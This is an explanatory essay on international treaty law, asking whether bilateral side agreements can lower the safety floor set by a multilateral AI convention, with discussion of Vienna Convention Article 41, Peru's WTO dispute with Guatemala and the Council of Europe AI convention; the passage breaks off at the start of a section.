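# Can bilateral agreements under a multilateral AI framework weaken shared safety standards?

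## Framework conventions, side agreements and three ways a standard can be lowered

A framework convention is a multilateral treaty (one between many states) that sets general duties and leaves the details to later agreements. The best-known example is the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992. Its members agreed to aim to stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere and to meet regularly to continue the work, but the treaty set no binding emission target for any country. Targets for industrialised countries came five years later in a separate treaty, the Kyoto Protocol, which each state could join or refuse. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) outlines the same approach for AI, in which a broad treaty sets out principles and creates institutions, and further action follows.

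Governments tend to choose a framework convention when they agree that a problem exists but disagree about what to do, so they deliberately leave gaps in the text. All the members may fill a gap with a protocol, which can take years, or a few of them may fill it sooner among themselves. A side agreement is an agreement or arrangement between some states on a matter that a multilateral treaty also covers. It may link two parties, meaning states bound by the treaty, or a party and a non-party. The worry is that two states could use a side agreement to escape a standard that they and everyone else have accepted.

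States have ordinary reasons for wanting side agreements. The most obvious is speed, since two governments can finish a text in months. By contrast, governments began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 under a UN treaty on inhumane weapons. In 2026 they were still trying to negotiate binding rules and had just suffered a setback, according to the journalist Goldberg's interview with Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation.

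CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* reports that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, sees a lack of trust as a basic obstacle to common AI safeguards. Two allies that already share intelligence face less of this obstacle, and they can also keep secrets. If a test shows how to make a model help with a biological weapon, there is a good case for telling one trusted partner but not 190 governments.

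Trade can also lead governments to seek bilateral agreements. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic, an American AI developer, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models after a reported safeguard bypass. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. A government whose banks or hospitals run on a foreign model may well decide it needs a written promise of access, and a bilateral agreement with the developer's home country is the natural way to get one.

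### Floors and derogations

An invented rule makes four terms easier to explain. Suppose an AI convention requires an independent body to test every model above a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP before its release. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, and they count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are arithmetic steps.

- The *floor* is the minimum standard that every party must meet: here, no model above 10^26 FLOP reaches the public without an independent test.
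- A *derogation* is an agreed departure that leaves less protection than the treaty requires, as when two parties agree that a developer's own test report will do for models sold between them.
- A *no-derogation clause* forbids side agreements from going below the floor, for instance by barring parties from any agreement that exempts a model from the independent test.
- A *permitted-improvement clause* allows parties, alone or together, to go above the floor, so that two of them could lower the threshold to 10^25 FLOP and test more models.

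Real agreements are harder to classify than these. Two parties might agree to accept each other's test results, so that a model that passes in one country needs no second test in the other. If the convention requires an independent test of each *model*, they have complied. If it requires each *party* to test the models on its own market, they have derogated from it, even though the model and the tester are the same. Some agreements will also raise the standard on one point and lower it on another, for example by adding earlier tests but withholding the results from the other parties. Whether such a package counts as an improvement depends on the wording of the clause.

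A framework convention adds a difficulty because its duties are loose. If the text requires only "appropriate measures" to test powerful models, two states could agree on a weak test and plausibly claim to have met the duty. The more a convention leaves to later protocols, the fewer standards it sets that a side agreement could violate, so a strict no-derogation clause in a vague treaty may protect very little.

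### Three meanings of "weaken"

People who say that a bilateral deal "weakens" a common standard may mean different things, and different evidence would settle each claim.

*Legal weakening* means that the side agreement changes the duty itself. In the invented example, two parties conclude a treaty under which the independent test no longer applies between them, and the change is valid. Treaty law has a default test for whether such a change is valid.

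*Practical weakening* leaves the duty where it was but makes a breach easier, or harder to detect. A small calculation shows the ways in which this can happen. Let *g* be what a state gains by breaching the convention, *p* the probability that the other parties find out, and *c* the cost to the state if they do. A deliberate breach then pays when

*g* > *p* × *c*.

If a breach is worth 10 and discovery would mean a loss of 40, a 50% chance of discovery is enough to deter it because the expected loss is 20, but a 20% chance is not because the expected loss is only 8. A side agreement can change the gain from a breach (*g*), the chance of discovery (*p*) or the loss if discovered (*c*) without changing the duty itself. Offering advanced chips to a partner that tests less strictly raises *g*. A rule that keeps incident reports confidential between two governments lowers *p*, and a powerful state's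 promise to shield its partner from penalties lowers *c*. Side agreements can also discourage breaches. Joint inspections raise *p*, and making chip supply conditional on compliance raises *c*.

The calculation covers only deliberate breach, but many states would miss a testing duty because they lack the means to meet it. In Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, cited World Bank figures of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. A side agreement that supplied testers to a country without any would strengthen the common standard in practice.

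*Political weakening* happens outside the treaty text, when a side agreement discourages states from joining the common treaty or making it stricter. A state that has already secured chips and model access from a powerful partner has less reason to bargain for them in a conference of 190 states, and the partner has given away something it could have offered there. A government also has a motive to make its own deal first if it fears that others will use safety to deny it the technology. Dwan, who worked on the UN's Global Digital Compact, told Goldberg that some developing countries had asked during the Compact negotiations whether "safety" was a way to do this.

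This is the hardest of the three to prove because it depends on what states would have done without the side agreement. There is also a reasonable argument that side agreements can have the opposite effect, with a small group moving first and others joining later. Balakrishnan called for flexible coalitions of willing states that stay open to latecomers, and CNA reports that he cited two Asia-Pacific trade agreements as models. One of them now extends to Latin America and the United Kingdom. Openness to new members seems to be the important condition. A closed deal between two governments can hardly grow in this way, though others might copy its terms.

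The same agreement can weaken a standard in one sense and strengthen it in another. If the two leading AI powers promised to report serious incidents only to each other, no legal duty would change, and each would learn more about the other's failures. But both might then see less need for a common treaty, which would cover little of the most advanced AI development without them.

### Binding and non-binding instruments

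All of this depends on the kind of document the states signed. A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, and a state that breaks one owes the other side a legal remedy. A memorandum of understanding or a joint declaration usually records what governments intend to do, and a government that drops it loses goodwill and perhaps some business. To tell whether the states meant to bind themselves, lawyers look at the document's wording and don't rely on its title. Wording such as "shall" and "enter into force" suggests a treaty, while "intend to" and "participants" suggest a non-binding document.

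Non-binding texts have practical attractions for governments. In many countries, a memorandum avoids the parliamentary approval that a treaty needs. A government may also keep a memorandum entirely secret, because the UN Charter's requirement that member states register their treaties with the UN, which publishes them, does not cover non-binding documents.

Most bilateral AI documents are non-binding. A memorandum cannot alter a treaty duty, so if two parties follow one that takes them below the treaty's minimum standard, they breach the treaty and the standard remains in force. Legal weakening is therefore not possible in most present cases. Practical and political weakening still are, because chips, money and confidential reports can move under a memorandum as easily as under a treaty. The lack of legal force may even help the parties avoid control, because they can argue that a memorandum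 falls outside a no-derogation clause that covers only "agreements". To close that gap, drafters have to write "agreements or arrangements" or an equivalent.

The same distinction applies to the common standard. If the multilateral text is itself non-binding, it creates no legal duty that anyone could derogate from.

### Where the multilateral rules stand in December 2026

No worldwide treaty on AI safety exists. The Council of Europe's AI convention is binding, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. There are two proposals at the UN, and they differ in the respect just described.

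Singapore raised the idea of a framework convention on AI safeguards on 26 September 2026, in Balakrishnan's speech to the UN General Assembly. IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026) presents the speech as a call for talks on a convention, but Balakrishnan said only that states should explore all options, "including the idea of" one. The dangers he had in mind were loss of human control over autonomous systems, the use of AI by rogue actors to build weapons of mass destruction, and economic and political upheaval. According to CNA, Singapore's approach would involve rigorous testing before deployment, limits on what autonomous systems may do, and a means for humans to intervene when a system behaves unexpectedly. Balakrishnan also raised the possibility of a new institution that would take on some functions of the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical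 standards, and of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states keep their nuclear commitments.

Nearly everything else is undecided. Balakrishnan told reporters after the speech that it was too early to conclude whether a convention was necessary. As a first step, he suggested scientific cooperation, with comparable test methods and quick cross-border reporting of serious incidents, which governments could begin while they still disagree about the rules. Negotiations have not started, so how high the floor would be and whether parties could make agreements below it remain unsettled.

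Other governments besides Singapore want something firmer than voluntary promises. President Erdogan of Turkey asked for a common legal framework during the same week, and Norway and Finland led a declaration in favour of binding government oversight of frontier models, the most advanced ones. Garekar counted over 20 countries and the European Union behind the declaration in September, and by 20 November Global Issues reported 32 states and the European Commission. The declaration is a political statement and does not commit its signatories to any particular test or threshold.

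The other proposal came from the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados hosted on 23 November. At its close, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists what it would include: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support so that every country can put these into practice. Gill had said before the summit that countries would use the framework to build their national systems, and that it is neither a treaty nor regulation. The Bridgetown talks also left out military uses.

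The reports differ on how much Guterres asked for. allAfrica reports that he called on states to "begin discussions". The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) and Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) both report that he asked states to develop the framework within a year. Either way, the work falls to his successor, since he leaves office at the end of December. Xinhua describes the summit's separate document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, as an appeal to governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in the Global South.

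Guterres also warned in Bridgetown against a race to the bottom on safety standards, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). A non-binding framework would give governments something to measure each other against, which may slow such a race, but it could not make a side agreement unlawful. Only practical and political weakening would arise under the Bridgetown proposal, whereas a convention on Singapore's model could lead to all three kinds.

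Neither proposal has the clear support of the United States or China, the states that matter most. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a Security Council meeting in September that international dialogue on AI must not drift toward "global governance". It puts China on the opposite side of the argument. An AFP report in The Express Tribune is more pessimistic about both powers, calling international regulation little more than a pipe dream while they compete for the lead.

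The wider UN membership is also far from agreement. On 25 November, two days after Bridgetown, a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). The United States and the European Union both objected. The draft was about who should host the discussion, not about the safety framework, and not every opponent is hostile to safety rules, since the European Commission backs the Norwegian and Finnish declaration. Even on that question, more states abstained or voted against than voted in favour.

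The UN's next scheduled meetings on AI are an informal General Assembly plenary on responsible AI on 15 December 2026 and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. Biometric Update describes the plenary as a way to build political support for the Dialogue. Governments are already signing bilateral AI documents, so any shared minimum standard will have to deal with side arrangements that predate it.

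## The default rule in treaty law and Peru's dispute with Guatemala

Some treaties contain their own rule on side agreements. Where a treaty has none, lawyers turn to the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which governs how states make, apply and end treaties. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, though American governments accept many of its rules as customary law, which binds states without ratification.

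Article 41 of the Convention deals with *inter se* modification (Latin for "between themselves"), a change to a multilateral treaty that applies only between the parties that agree to it. States can have good reasons for wanting one. *Agreements to modify multilateral treaties between certain of the parties only* (Dörr and Schmalenbach, 2012) points out that amending a treaty with many members is extremely difficult. A few parties may also prefer to set themselves a higher standard without waiting for the rest. The International Law Commission, the UN panel of legal experts that drafted the article, was more suspicious. Its commentary in *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) warns that a change between a few parties is more likely than a general amendment to conflict with the treaty's purpose, and adds that such agreements had sometimes overridden the objections of interested states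 in the past.

### Article 41 as a series of questions

In practice, Article 41 comes down to five questions about a proposed side agreement.

1. Does the multilateral treaty provide for this kind of modification? If so, the parties may make it within the limits the treaty sets, and only the question of notice remains.
2. Does the treaty forbid it? A no-derogation clause would settle the matter here.
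3. Would it affect the other parties' enjoyment of their rights under the treaty, or the performance of their duties?
4. Does it depart from a provision that the treaty needs in order to achieve its object and purpose as a whole?
5. Have the parties notified the others of the planned agreement and of the change it would make?

If the treaty neither provides for the modification nor forbids it, the agreement has to pass both the test on rights and the test on purpose, as the International Law Commission stressed.

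The invented AI convention from the previous section requires an independent test before release. Two parties, A and B, agree to accept developers' own test reports between themselves instead, and a third party, C, objects. The convention has no clause on side agreements, so its text does not expressly allow or forbid this one.

A and B would argue that C has lost nothing, since models on C's market still need an independent test. C has to show an effect on its rights or duties under the treaty, which the Commission's commentary explains as prejudice to the other parties' rights or an addition to their burdens. Losing customers to a developer that skipped the test is not enough, because the convention gives C no right to customers. C has a better case if the convention obliges each party to keep untested models away from its own public. Once A's untested model is on sale in B, people in C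 may well be able to use it over the internet, and C must then pay to block a model that it could previously have trusted.

The Commission illustrated the condition about a treaty's purpose with a disarmament treaty. Two parties that change its main limits between themselves defeat that purpose, so Article 41 does not allow the change. The same might apply to an AI convention built around a precise limit. If the convention's aim is as broad as "safe AI", C's task is harder, because A and B can argue that a single exemption is compatible with that aim.

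The Commission's 1964 draft required the parties to notify the others only after they had concluded the agreement. After governments commented on the draft, the Commission moved the notice earlier, to the stage when negotiations are mature but the agreement does not yet exist, so that the other parties can object in time. According to Dörr and Schmalenbach, scholars still disagree about whether the two states must send a further notice when they conclude the agreement. Either way, a binding agreement that A and B kept secret would breach the notice rule even if its content were harmless.

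Two parties may also want to suspend a duty temporarily, for instance because the only accredited test laboratory has closed. Article 58 permits this on nearly the same conditions as Article 41 sets for modifications. However, Article 41 bars parties from derogating from a provision that is essential to the treaty's purpose, whereas Article 58 requires the suspension itself to be compatible with that purpose. A short suspension of an important provision might therefore be lawful even if a permanent change would not be. If A and B renewed a six-month suspension every six months, C could reasonably ask a tribunal to treat it as a modification.

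### Non-parties and conflicting duties

Article 41 covers only agreements between parties, so it does not apply to a deal between a party and a non-party. This is a large gap for AI because the United States or China might well stay outside a convention.

Under Article 34, a treaty creates no duties or rights for a state without that state's consent. If A signs a chip supply agreement with N, which is not a party to the convention, the convention's testing rule does not bind N, so N can ask A to waive the rule without breaking any promise. The agreement between A and N also cannot reduce A's obligations to C. If A wants N to follow the testing rule, N can accept it expressly in writing under Article 35 without joining the convention.

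A may then owe conflicting duties to different states. Suppose it has promised to release a model to N's hospitals on 1 March, but the convention forbids release until a test ends in May. Article 30, on successive treaties about the same subject, deals with each pair of states separately. The convention governs relations between A and C, and the supply agreement governs relations between A and N. Both duties stand, so A has to break one. Koskenniemi (2006), in *Fragmentation of International Law*, a set of draft conclusions on conflicts between rules written for the Commission, accepted that no general rule can determine which one A should break. A is responsible for the breach whichever it chooses.

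Between states that have joined both treaties, the later treaty prevails where the two conflict. For AI, the later treaty could well be the convention. If A and B make a binding agreement in 2027 and both join a convention in 2030, their agreement continues only as far as it is compatible with the convention. In Koskenniemi's view, the preference for the later treaty is strongest where the treaties share institutions or aims, as a framework treaty and the treaties that implement it usually do.

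If the convention comes first, A and B cannot rely on the later date of their side agreement alone. The agreement must still pass Article 41's tests on rights and purpose, because Article 30 does not override them. Drafters can avoid much of this trouble with a clause stating which treaty prevails, and Article 30 gives effect to such clauses.

### When a side agreement fails the test

The Vienna Convention gives C little basis for asking a court to strike down an unlawful agreement between A and B. Article 42 allows challenges to a treaty's validity only on grounds set out in the Convention. These include error, fraud, corruption, coercion and conflict with a peremptory norm, a rule that no state may set aside, such as the ban on genocide. Conflict with an earlier treaty is not one of them. The agreement therefore remains binding between A and B, even though carrying it out breaches their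 duties to C.

The usual consequence is state responsibility, which requires A and B to stop the breach and repair the damage. The International Law Commission thought that concluding an agreement incompatible with the treaty's purpose could raise a question of responsibility even before anyone acted on it.

If the breach is serious enough to count as "material", Article 60 gives the other parties further options. They can agree unanimously to suspend or end the treaty, and a party that the breach specially affects can suspend it towards the state at fault. If a material breach by one party radically changes the position of every other, any of them may suspend its own performance. These remedies are strange for a safety treaty, because C would be responding to A's untested models by releasing untested models of its own, which would increase the risk to the people the convention was meant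 to protect.

### Do AI safety limits depend on one another?

Gerald Fitzmaurice, a British lawyer who led the Commission's work on treaties in the late 1950s, sorted duties under multilateral treaties by whether and how each party's performance depends on that of the others. A *reciprocal* duty operates between pairs of parties. If A withdraws privileges from B's diplomats, for example, B can do the same to A's without affecting C. An *interdependent* duty is one that each party performs on the understanding that all the others will too. In disarmament, for example, a state that is scrapping its missiles because its rivals are scrapping theirs loses its reason to continue when one of them stops. An *integral* duty, such as the duty to prevent genocide, binds each party whatever the others do.

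Fitzmaurice wanted side agreements to be void to the extent that they directly conflicted with an interdependent or integral treaty on an important point. The Commission did not adopt this, and Article 41 does not make such agreements void. Koskenniemi came close to reviving the idea in a 2006 draft, where he concluded that a rule purporting to set aside a non-derogable rule is invalid. But the draft did not bind states, and his conclusion is hard to reconcile with the Vienna Convention's closed list of grounds for invalidity.

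The draft is more useful for its list of signs that a rule permits no derogation. Apart from an express intention to forbid derogation, lawyers can look at the nature of the rule and ask whether a derogation would frustrate its purpose, hurt third parties who benefit from it or upset the treaty's balance of rights and duties. A limit on releasing dangerous models shows most of these signs. Software crosses borders easily, and a model that helps someone make a biological weapon threatens people far from the two countries that agreed to skip the test. The other parties may have agreed to testing only because their competitors did too. On this argument, AI safety limits are interdependent, so loosening them for A and B harms everyone and Article 41 rules it out.

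The argument is persuasive for some limits but not for all of them. Cross-border harm alone does not make a duty interdependent in Fitzmaurice's sense. A duty is interdependent if a state would no longer have reason to perform it once others stopped. Suppose that each country, by testing its own models, saves itself 5 in accidents at home and saves its neighbour another 5. If testing costs 2, a country gains 3 by testing even when its neighbour does not. If testing costs 8, a country loses 3 by testing alone, but each country gains 2 if both test (5 + 5 − 8). Each country's testing depends on the other's only when testing costs 8.

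A cap on the compute used to train a model probably places a heavy burden on a state that complies alone, because the state may give up a commercial or military lead. In this respect, the cap closely resembles a disarmament limit. A test that delays release by a few weeks is a less clear example, since a government may want the test anyway to protect its own public. Nobody has reliable figures for these burdens, so a tribunal would have to judge them from the treaty's text and negotiating history. Drafters therefore have good reason to state in the convention that the limit is interdependent and that no two parties may relax it between themselves.

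Some AI duties are owed separately between each pair of parties. Suppose a convention requires each party to report an AI incident within 48 hours to any state that the incident affects, and A and B agree to allow each other five days. C still receives reports within 48 hours and its duties do not change, so the agreement probably satisfies Article 41. Duties to help another party investigate a developer, or to train its testers, could work the same way. But if the convention requires every report to go to a common body that warns all the parties, the agreement between A and B also delays warnings to C.

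Human rights duties raise a different problem. A and B might agree to skip the required checks on AI systems that decide visa applications from each other's citizens. C's position would not change, but the applicants would lose protection. The duty is integral, so the two states could not defend the agreement by pointing to their mutual consent. Even if the agreement passed the test on other parties' rights, it would most likely fail the test on the treaty's purpose.

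### Peru's price range system

The best-known modern attempt to use Article 41 came from a trade dispute at the World Trade Organization (WTO), *Peru – Agricultural Products*. Peru imposed extra import duties on certain types of rice, sugar, maize and milk (Izadnia, 2015, *Peru – Agricultural Products, DS457*). It calculated a floor price from world prices and fixed it for six months. Every two weeks, it compared the floor with a reference price, an average of current world prices. When the reference price was below the floor, Peru added the difference to the normal tariff. With a floor of $400 a tonne, for example, importers would pay an extra $50 if the reference price was $350, and $70 if it fell to $330.

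WTO members have promised not to do this. Article 4.2 of the Agreement on Agriculture bars "variable import levies", charges that a formula adjusts automatically, because exporters cannot predict them. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main WTO treaty on goods, also bars extra import charges not recorded in a member's list of commitments. Guatemala brought a complaint on 12 April 2013.

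Peru argued in its defence that Guatemala had already agreed to the system. The two countries had signed a free trade agreement in December 2011, under which Peru "may maintain its Price Range System" for listed products. Another clause gave the trade agreement priority over WTO rules where they conflicted. *Waiving WTO Rights in an FTA* (2014), a comment on the first-instance panel's ruling, doubts that Guatemala had given up its right to a hearing, but accepts that it had consented to the system in substance for at least some products. Peru relied on that consent and argued that the agreement had modified the WTO rules between the two countries under Article 41.

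Peru had not ratified the trade agreement and it was not in force, so the panel declined to decide whether such an agreement could modify WTO obligations. Peru appealed, and in July 2015 the WTO Appellate Body upheld the rulings against the extra duties.

Peru had also asked the Appellate Body to interpret the WTO rules in light of the trade agreement. The judges replied that this went beyond interpretation and amounted to a claim that the two countries had changed the rules. They also worried that the same WTO provision could then mean different things for different members. They found the trade agreement itself ambiguous because one clause confirmed both countries' existing WTO rights and duties, so permission to keep the price system did not clearly extend to a version that broke WTO law.

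The judges were then not convinced that Article 41 applied, even if the trade agreement did allow a breach of WTO rules. The WTO treaties have their own provisions on amendments, waivers and regional trade agreements, and these prevail over the general rule in the Vienna Convention. For free trade areas in goods, the relevant provision is Article XXIV of the GATT, which permits some departures from WTO rules if the members of the new area do not raise their barriers against outsiders. In an earlier case about Turkish textile imports, the Appellate Body had added that a state must introduce such a measure when it forms the area, and must show that it could not have formed the area without the measure.

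Peru never invoked Article XXIV, and both countries accepted that an agreement not yet in force could not benefit from it. The judges still said that the article exists to ease trade and bring economies closer together. They did not read it as a broad defence for trade agreements that roll back WTO rights and duties.

The ruling matters for treaty law but should be treated cautiously as a precedent. The trade agreement was ambiguous and not in force, so the Appellate Body could have rejected Peru's argument without discussing Article 41. The discussion was also controversial. *Peru--Agricultural Products* (2015), a comment on the ruling, treats it as an apparent rejection of an important argument by the trade lawyer Joost Pauwelyn and others. Pauwelyn regards most WTO duties as reciprocal because trade flows between pairs of countries, so in his view two members can vary many of those duties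 between themselves. The comment favors reaching the same result by finding that Peru's deal failed Article 41's own conditions.

The Commission's fragmentation report had also been more open to such deals. According to *ILC Report on "Fragmentation" is Out and Favors Close WTO-International Law Link* (2006), it accepted that some WTO members could agree to restrict trade among themselves, contrary to WTO rules, as long as they respected the rights of others. This is close to Article 41's ordinary test. The Appellate Body's approach is stricter because a deal must also follow one of the routes the WTO treaties provide.

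If an AI convention had a detailed clause on side agreements, a tribunal could reason in the same way. States making a side agreement would then have to satisfy that clause, and could not rely on Article 41 if they failed. If the convention had no such clause, Article 41 would apply, and it would be uncertain whether a given limit is interdependent.

### Enforcement since 2019

Guatemala won, and the WTO's members adopted the rulings on 31 July 2015, according to the WTO. The two countries then went to arbitration over how long Peru had to comply. The Taiwan WTO Center's *Peru — Additional Duty on Imports of Certain Agricultural Products* lists an addendum to a notice of an agreed settlement as late as April 2025, twelve years after the complaint.

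A similar complaint would now face a further obstacle. The Appellate Body has lacked enough members to hear new appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocks appointments. *Trade: US again extends Appellate Body paralysis* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the United States did so for the 98th time on 23 June 2026, rejecting a request from 130 WTO members. Panels still hear cases, but a losing member can prevent the WTO from adopting a ruling by filing an appeal that the Appellate Body cannot hear. IISD's *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis* found that losing members had generally done this. The United States did so after losing a case about tax credits under its Inflation Reduction Act (South Centre, 2026).

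According to IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing*, panels still treat the Appellate Body's past decisions as authoritative, so Guatemala could expect to win before a panel if its dispute with Peru arose today. Peru could then appeal and leave the case unresolved. Its legal duty would be the same as in 2015, but it could expect lighter consequences for a breach. This is the practical weakening described earlier, and it makes a side agreement attractive even when both governments know it is unlawful.

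Some WTO members have built a partial substitute for the Appellate Body. The Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, which emerged in 2020, lets participating governments use arbitrators instead, but the United States has not joined. In *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems*, Lari-Williams considers the arrangement a better guide to the future than the WTO's ministerial conference of March 2026, which reduced dispute settlement reform to a "footnote". A month later, according to participants cited by Third World Network, the United States questioned whether even a reformed system would be viable and hinted at settling trade disputes bilaterally.

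A state in Peru's position might argue that the paralysis shows the WTO's system has failed, so its special clauses no longer displace Article 41. Koskenniemi's draft provides that general law applies again when a special regime fails, and it lists the failure of the regime's institutions as one possible sign. The argument seems weak for now, because the draft reserves this idea for regimes with no reasonable prospect of meeting their objectives, and the WTO still has working panels and members who have found another way to hear appeals. Even if the argument succeeded, the state's side agreement would still have to meet Article 41's conditions, and it could fail to do so.

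## The Council of Europe's AI convention

The *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* (Council of Europe, 2024) is the first multilateral treaty written to bind states on AI. It has its own clauses on side agreements, so Article 41 of the Vienna Convention matters only for questions those clauses don't cover. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states that is separate from the European Union, opened the treaty for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Eleven non-members, including the United States, Canada and Japan, helped negotiate it and may also join.

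### What the parties must do

The convention aims to make everything people do with AI systems, from design to retirement, fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party must have measures that protect privacy, guard against discrimination and hold someone accountable for harm. People whose rights are significantly affected by a system must be able to get enough information to contest its decisions, and must be able to complain to an authority.

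Article 16 is the closest thing to a safety rule in the convention. It requires parties to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must include monitoring, written records and, "where appropriate", testing before a system is first used. It does not specify any tests or set a compute threshold, and each party decides whether any use of AI should be banned.

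In the explanatory report published with the treaty, the drafters stress how much freedom governments keep (Council of Europe, 2024). A party can rely on its existing laws or on non-binding official guidance. The drafters also intended only to apply existing human rights to AI, not to create new ones. The report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, but Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, treats it as an important source for understanding what states accepted.

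### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

Albania became the convention's 21st signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Fifteen of the signatories are Council of Europe members. The others are the European Union, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the EU has ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). None of the 27 EU countries has signed in its own name.

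The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count towards the three. The convention enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month period after the fifth ratification. For it to apply in December 2026, the fifth ratification had to arrive by the end of August. In late October, the Dutch government's treaty register, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed only one. The convention is therefore not in force, and if the register was up to date, the earliest possible date is 1 February 2027.

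Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian news analysis, gives two reasons for the delay. Ratification can require a parliamentary vote and new national rules, which take longer than signing. Governments may also be wary of the body that would start work once the treaty took effect, because it could gradually turn loose duties into shared expectations.

In the meantime, as Portfolio points out, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires signatories to refrain from acts that would defeat the AI convention's object and purpose. The bar for a breach is high. Two signatories that agreed to build a shared system for tracking journalists might well breach this obligation, but an agreement to keep less detailed records of risk probably would not.

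### The clauses on side agreements

Article 22 lets a party grant wider protection than the convention requires. The text mentions only "a Party", but the drafters explain that it also safeguards existing and future binding international agreements that add protection. Two parties could therefore agree to require independent testing of every AI system in their courts. The article does not address agreements that reduce protection.

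Article 21 prevents a government from using the convention as an excuse to cut back rights that people already have under national law or another treaty. Although it contains the word "derogating", it does not stop two parties from agreeing to terms that fall below the convention. Their other human rights treaties still bind them.

Article 27(1) allows parties that have "already concluded" an agreement on matters the convention covers, or have "otherwise established relations" on them, to continue applying it if they do so in a manner "not inconsistent with the object and purpose" of the convention. The Council of Europe's explanatory report mentions trade agreements as an example. Some of these restrict when a government may demand a company's source code. Parties could probably keep such a rule if they still had some way to examine an AI system that was harming people's rights.

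This test is looser than the floor, because an older agreement might fall short of one duty, such as documenting risks, and still be consistent with the treaty's overall aim. Article 27(1) therefore permits a limited derogation for older agreements.

The cutoff date for an agreement to count as "already concluded" is unclear. The drafters refer to agreements made "prior to this Framework Convention", which could mean before the signing ceremony in 2024 or before the convention takes effect. The second reading seems better, because the article uses the word "Parties" and a state becomes a party only when the convention is in force for it. On that reading, agreements that signatories make now, such as the UK's with Canada and Norway, would qualify if the states concerned later ratified the convention. Two signatories that wanted a looser arrangement would then have a reason to conclude it before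 ratifying.

A separate clause, Article 27(2), provides that EU members apply EU rules among themselves, as long as this does not prejudice the convention's purpose or its full application towards other parties. The same applies to non-members to the extent that EU rules bind them. The clause has no cut-off date, so it also covers future EU law. If the EU weakened its AI Act, the law through which it is implementing the convention, its members could apply the weaker rules among themselves as long as these did not conflict with the convention's purpose.

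### The words missing from Article 27(1)

The Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime includes wording on future agreements that Article 27(1) leaves out. Its Article 39(2) also begins with parties that have "already concluded" an agreement, but adds "or should they in future do so". Parties to the Budapest Convention may therefore make new agreements on cybercrime, provided these are consistent with its "objectives and principles".

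The Council of Europe gives the Budapest drafters' reasons for this wording in its explanatory report on the treaty. Its criminal-law conventions usually allow later agreements that supplement or strengthen the convention or help to apply its principles. The drafters thought this test could cause problems when applied to cybercrime. They expected governments to keep using other legal-assistance treaties, many of which had worked for years, and did not want each one to depend on proof that it strengthened cooperation. They added that parties still could not accept obligations that would defeat the convention's purpose.

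| Clause | Earlier agreements | Later agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Usual clause in the Council's criminal-law conventions | Parties may apply them if this helps international cooperation | Parties may make them to supplement or strengthen the convention, or to help apply its principles |
| Budapest Convention, Article 39(2) | Parties may apply them consistently with its objectives and principles | The same rule |
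| AI convention, Article 27(1) | Parties may apply them consistently with its object and purpose | No rule |

The AI convention's explanatory report does not explain why the convention leaves out later agreements. Under Article 41 of the Vienna Convention, the test is whether a treaty prohibits a modification, and leaving out a permission does not amount to a prohibition. One could still argue that the drafters meant to forbid later agreements, since they did not use the Council of Europe's existing wording that allowed them.

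Articles 22 and 27(1) make more sense when read together. Earlier agreements may continue if they respect the convention's purpose, and later ones may add protection. No clause permits a later agreement that reduces protection, so Article 41 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties governs it. Such an agreement must not affect the other parties' rights or conflict with the AI convention's purpose, and the states making it must notify the other parties. A tribunal that followed the reasoning in Peru's case might be stricter and allow only agreements that the AI convention's own clauses permit.

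The omission makes it harder for two parties to agree on standards below the convention's minimum. Under the Budapest wording, they could rely on an express permission and would have to meet only its consistency test. Under the AI convention, they must also show that they have not harmed the other parties' rights.

In one respect, however, the Budapest wording would have been stricter, because its test refers to principles as well as objectives. The AI convention has a chapter of principles, including transparency and accountability. Two parties could abandon one of these principles and still argue that their agreement served the treaty's general aim. That argument would be much weaker under a Budapest-style clause.

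Neither Article 27(1) nor Article 41 covers an agreement between a party and a non-party. The convention encourages but does not require parties to help non-parties act consistently with its terms.

### What lies outside the floor

A side agreement can only go below the floor on matters that the convention covers, and Article 3 leaves a great deal out.

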